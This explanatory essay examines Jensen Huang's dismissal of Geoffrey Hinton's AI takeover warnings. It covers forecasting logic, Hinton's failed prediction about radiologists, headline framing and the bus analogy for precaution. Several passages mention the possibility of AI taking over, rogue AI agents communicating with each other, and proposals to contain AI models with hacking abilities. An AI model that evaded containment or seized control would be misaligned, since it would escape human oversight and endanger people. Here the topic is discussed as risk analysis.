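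Huang's loose use of "predictions" is common. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026) describes him as objecting to "predictions that AI could destroy humanity", although saying that AI could do something only claims that it is possible. Many people, including professional forecasters, call any statement about the future a prediction. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when someone judges the statement right or wrong, as Huang did.

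### Can a 10% estimate be wrong?

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, and another gives it 1%. An onlooker with no reason to prefer either gives each a 50% chance of having the right number. If the event doesn't happen by then, the onlooker should lower the 10% forecaster's chance of being right to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, because the 10% forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the 1% forecaster 99%.

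The table repeats the sum for bolder forecasters, each starting level with a rival who said 1%.

| What the forecaster said | Credence if nothing happens | Credence if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| "It will happen" (100%) | 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 48% | 91% |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said it would loses all of the onlooker's credence. One who gave it a 10% chance loses about two percentage points. One who gave it 50%, which is close to Hinton's own view before he allows for other people's, still keeps about a third of the onlooker's credence.

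So Huang can't show that the 10% is wrong by pointing out that AI hasn't destroyed anything. It is also too early to try, because the ten-year span Hinton discussed on Newsnight runs until 2036. Most of his other estimates have no end date.

This does little to vindicate Hinton, because an estimate consistent with almost any outcome short of catastrophe is hard to check. Weather forecasters also give 10% estimates, but they do so many times a year, so anyone can count whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. If the two forecasters above gave the same estimates for a series of unrelated events, and none of the events happened, it would take 31 of them to bring credence in the 10% forecaster below 5%. Nobody can run 31 separate tests of whether AI takes over. Only a takeover would strongly favour the higher estimate, and that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

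Huang's complaint about science is therefore fair, but it applies to low estimates as well. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is also estimating it, with the same shortage of evidence.

### The radiologists

Huang did cite one real failure, Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

Hinton gave that advice in 2016, at a machine learning conference in Toronto. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would do better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Unlike his remark about takeover, this was a definite claim with a time frame, and it came with advice that people could act on.

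Both dates have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's figure that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had grown by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

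Some rebuttals dispute claims Hinton didn't make. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) answers him in its headline with a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hinton's forecast wasn't about these technologists, who operate the scanners.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates what Hinton predicted from what he prescribed. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, which was within his expertise. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do and on how hospitals, regulators and insurers behave. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

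Hinton now calls his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction". In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he gave two reasons. Demand for scans is elastic, so hospitals do more of them when AI makes them cheaper to read. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he was "way early".

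He had said much the same in 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had been wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His claim about direction has some support. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation. But the date was part of the forecast, and without it, the claim that AI will eventually read the scans is about as hard to check as a 10% chance of takeover.

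Reporters have exaggerated this forecast too. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Hinton declared AI "would soon kill the radiology profession", and AuntMinnie reported that he predicted AI could do everything radiologists do. Hinton said it would "do better than radiologists", and he has since said he meant image analysis. He is partly responsible for the misreading, because he also said to stop training radiologists and compared them to a falling coyote, which made it sound as if he meant the whole job.

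The failure is a good reason to discount Hinton's dates, and some reason to distrust him when he finds something obvious. It doesn't support Huang's "all". Hinton told the Guardian that a few years ago people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". That counts in his favour, although he didn't say when he had forecast it or how firmly.

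Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiology also shows where his reasoning is most likely to go wrong. He was confident about what AI would be able to do, and inferred directly from that what would happen to people's jobs. The argument for an AI takeover has a similar gap, between what AI systems could do and what they would want, but on 60 Minutes he acknowledged it. A report that leaves out "I'm not saying it will happen" makes him appear to repeat his mistake about radiology.

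Confident forecasts can do harm. Eight years after the Toronto remark, a radiology trainee wrote in The New Republic of knowing "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Huang, who worries about the same thing on a larger scale, told Klein that talk of AI doom could scare young people away from college. If he is right, an article that reports a possibility as a prediction adds to that harm without giving readers better information about the risk.

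### Should 60 Minutes have challenged him?

Gans recalls that nobody on stage with Hinton in 2016 objected to what he said. The other speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Gary Marcus thought 60 Minutes was just as easy on Hinton in 2023, and wrote in his column on the interview that Pelley "could and should" have pushed him. One reader commented that an interviewer should ask about the radiologists before taking any of Hinton's predictions seriously. Another thought Marcus was too hard on Pelley, because most people had heard only hype about neural networks for decades and weren't prepared to argue.

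The criticism is fair where Hinton answered without qualification. When he said that AI systems understand and that they will become self-aware, Pelley didn't ask how he knew or when they would become self-aware. If Pelley had asked about radiologists, viewers would have learned that Hinton had once been just as sure of a prediction that didn't come true by his first deadline.

That criticism is less fair for the takeover exchange. Pelley asked a sceptical question, "Why would they want to?", and Hinton answered with the hedge that several outlets later cut. But Pelley didn't ask how likely a takeover was, at least in the part that CBS broadcast. Hinton might well have refused to say, as he had when another CBS interviewer asked in March, but a refusal on air would have made it much harder for anyone to report the remark as a forecast.

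### Would you get on the bus?

Hinton's bus comparison rests on a standard rule for decisions under risk. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, and a precaution is worth taking if the reduction in expected loss outweighs its drawbacks.

If a crash would be 10,000 times as bad for a passenger as waiting for the next bus, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a crash is above one in 10,000, or 0.01%. An estimate of 10% could therefore be a thousand times too high before the decision changed.

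Hinton can call his number a wild guess and still think that people should act on it, because a risk can justify precautions even when nobody can predict the harm. People would refuse to board a bus that they thought had a serious chance of crashing, without waiting for an expert to show that it would crash.

But the comparison makes the choice look easier than it is. Hinton's passenger has been told the probability, presumably by someone who knows about buses, whereas nobody has a reliable source for the 10%. The passenger also loses almost nothing by waiting, and waiting removes the danger completely. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing a great deal if the technology delivers even part of what its supporters expect, and most proposed measures would only reduce the risk.

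The size of the risk starts to matter when a precaution is expensive and only partly works. Suppose a set of rules would remove a tenth of the risk. The rules would cut a 10% risk by one percentage point but a 1% risk by only a tenth of a point, so at the lower risk they would have to cost a tenth as much to be worthwhile. Unlike a passenger deciding whether to board a bus, a government considering such rules can't ignore the difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk.

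A passenger can also stay off the bus without anyone else's agreement. Klein questioned Huang about competition between AI companies, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 AI lab employees said it puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. If the employees are right, a company that stops alone gives up the benefits but leaves most of the risk in place.

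Another weakness of the rule is that a large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, however unlikely the danger. The argument therefore needs more than a bare possibility. When Hinton told Pelley that a takeover was "a possibility", he gave viewers a reason to find out how likely it was, but no way to work out how much to spend on preventing it. He could make the bus comparison only after he had given a number.

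Hinton asks for safety oversight of AI, which is much less than giving it up. According to Constantin, on the day the Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter proposing a global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and log each failure.

Despite Huang's irritation, the two men are closer on containment and outside checks than an argument over failed predictions suggests. Dina reports that Huang supports outside safety auditors, and that he told Klein that if labs have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". This is notable because Huang sells the chips those labs run on.

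Treating a warning as a prediction also makes the person who gave it look wrong if the harm is prevented. If mechanics fix the brakes and the bus arrives safely, nobody concludes that the person who pointed out the worn brakes was wrong. But if newspapers had quoted that person as saying the bus would crash, he or she would look foolish. Passengers who believed the newspapers might also not see much point in calling a mechanic.

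### What do readers take from a headline?

All this assumes that readers notice the difference between "could" and "will". Psychologists have tested whether they do, using other kinds of news but not the coverage of Hinton's interview.

In four experiments reported in *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017), people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly they implied that one thing caused another. Participants treated a headline saying that something "makes" children behave better as a stronger claim than one with "can make", and put "might" lower still. They didn't consistently separate "might cause" from "linked to". The experiments tested causal claims, not forecasts, but they suggest that the "could" and "might" in most of the October 2023 headlines made the claims sound weaker to readers than flat predictions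 would have.

An accurate article doesn't reliably correct the impression left by a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people articles whose headlines stressed a secondary point over the main one. One factual article reported a small recent rise in burglaries and a larger fall over the longer term. With factual articles, a misleading headline affected what people remembered, but they could still reason sensibly from the facts. With opinion pieces, it distorted the conclusions they drew from the same text. The researchers' explanation is that a headline influences how people read the article, and that people then struggle to revise their first impression.

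An article about Hinton's views on takeover is probably more like the opinion pieces, since it reports an expert's judgement about something readers can't check for themselves. If so, printing his full hedge in the tenth paragraph would only partly make up for leaving it out of the headline or opening sentence.

In *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues showed people science news stories with and without caveats, such as a sentence saying that more research was needed. Readers of the versions with caveats took the findings more cautiously, and the researchers found no loss of interest. "I'm not saying it will happen" is livelier than most caveats, so any editor who cut it for fear of boring people seems unlikely to have gained readers.

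The largest test on AI risk itself is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias, and people still worried more about immediate harms. The experiments compared topics rather than degrees of certainty, so they don't show how much more "AI will take over" would alarm a reader than "AI could take over".
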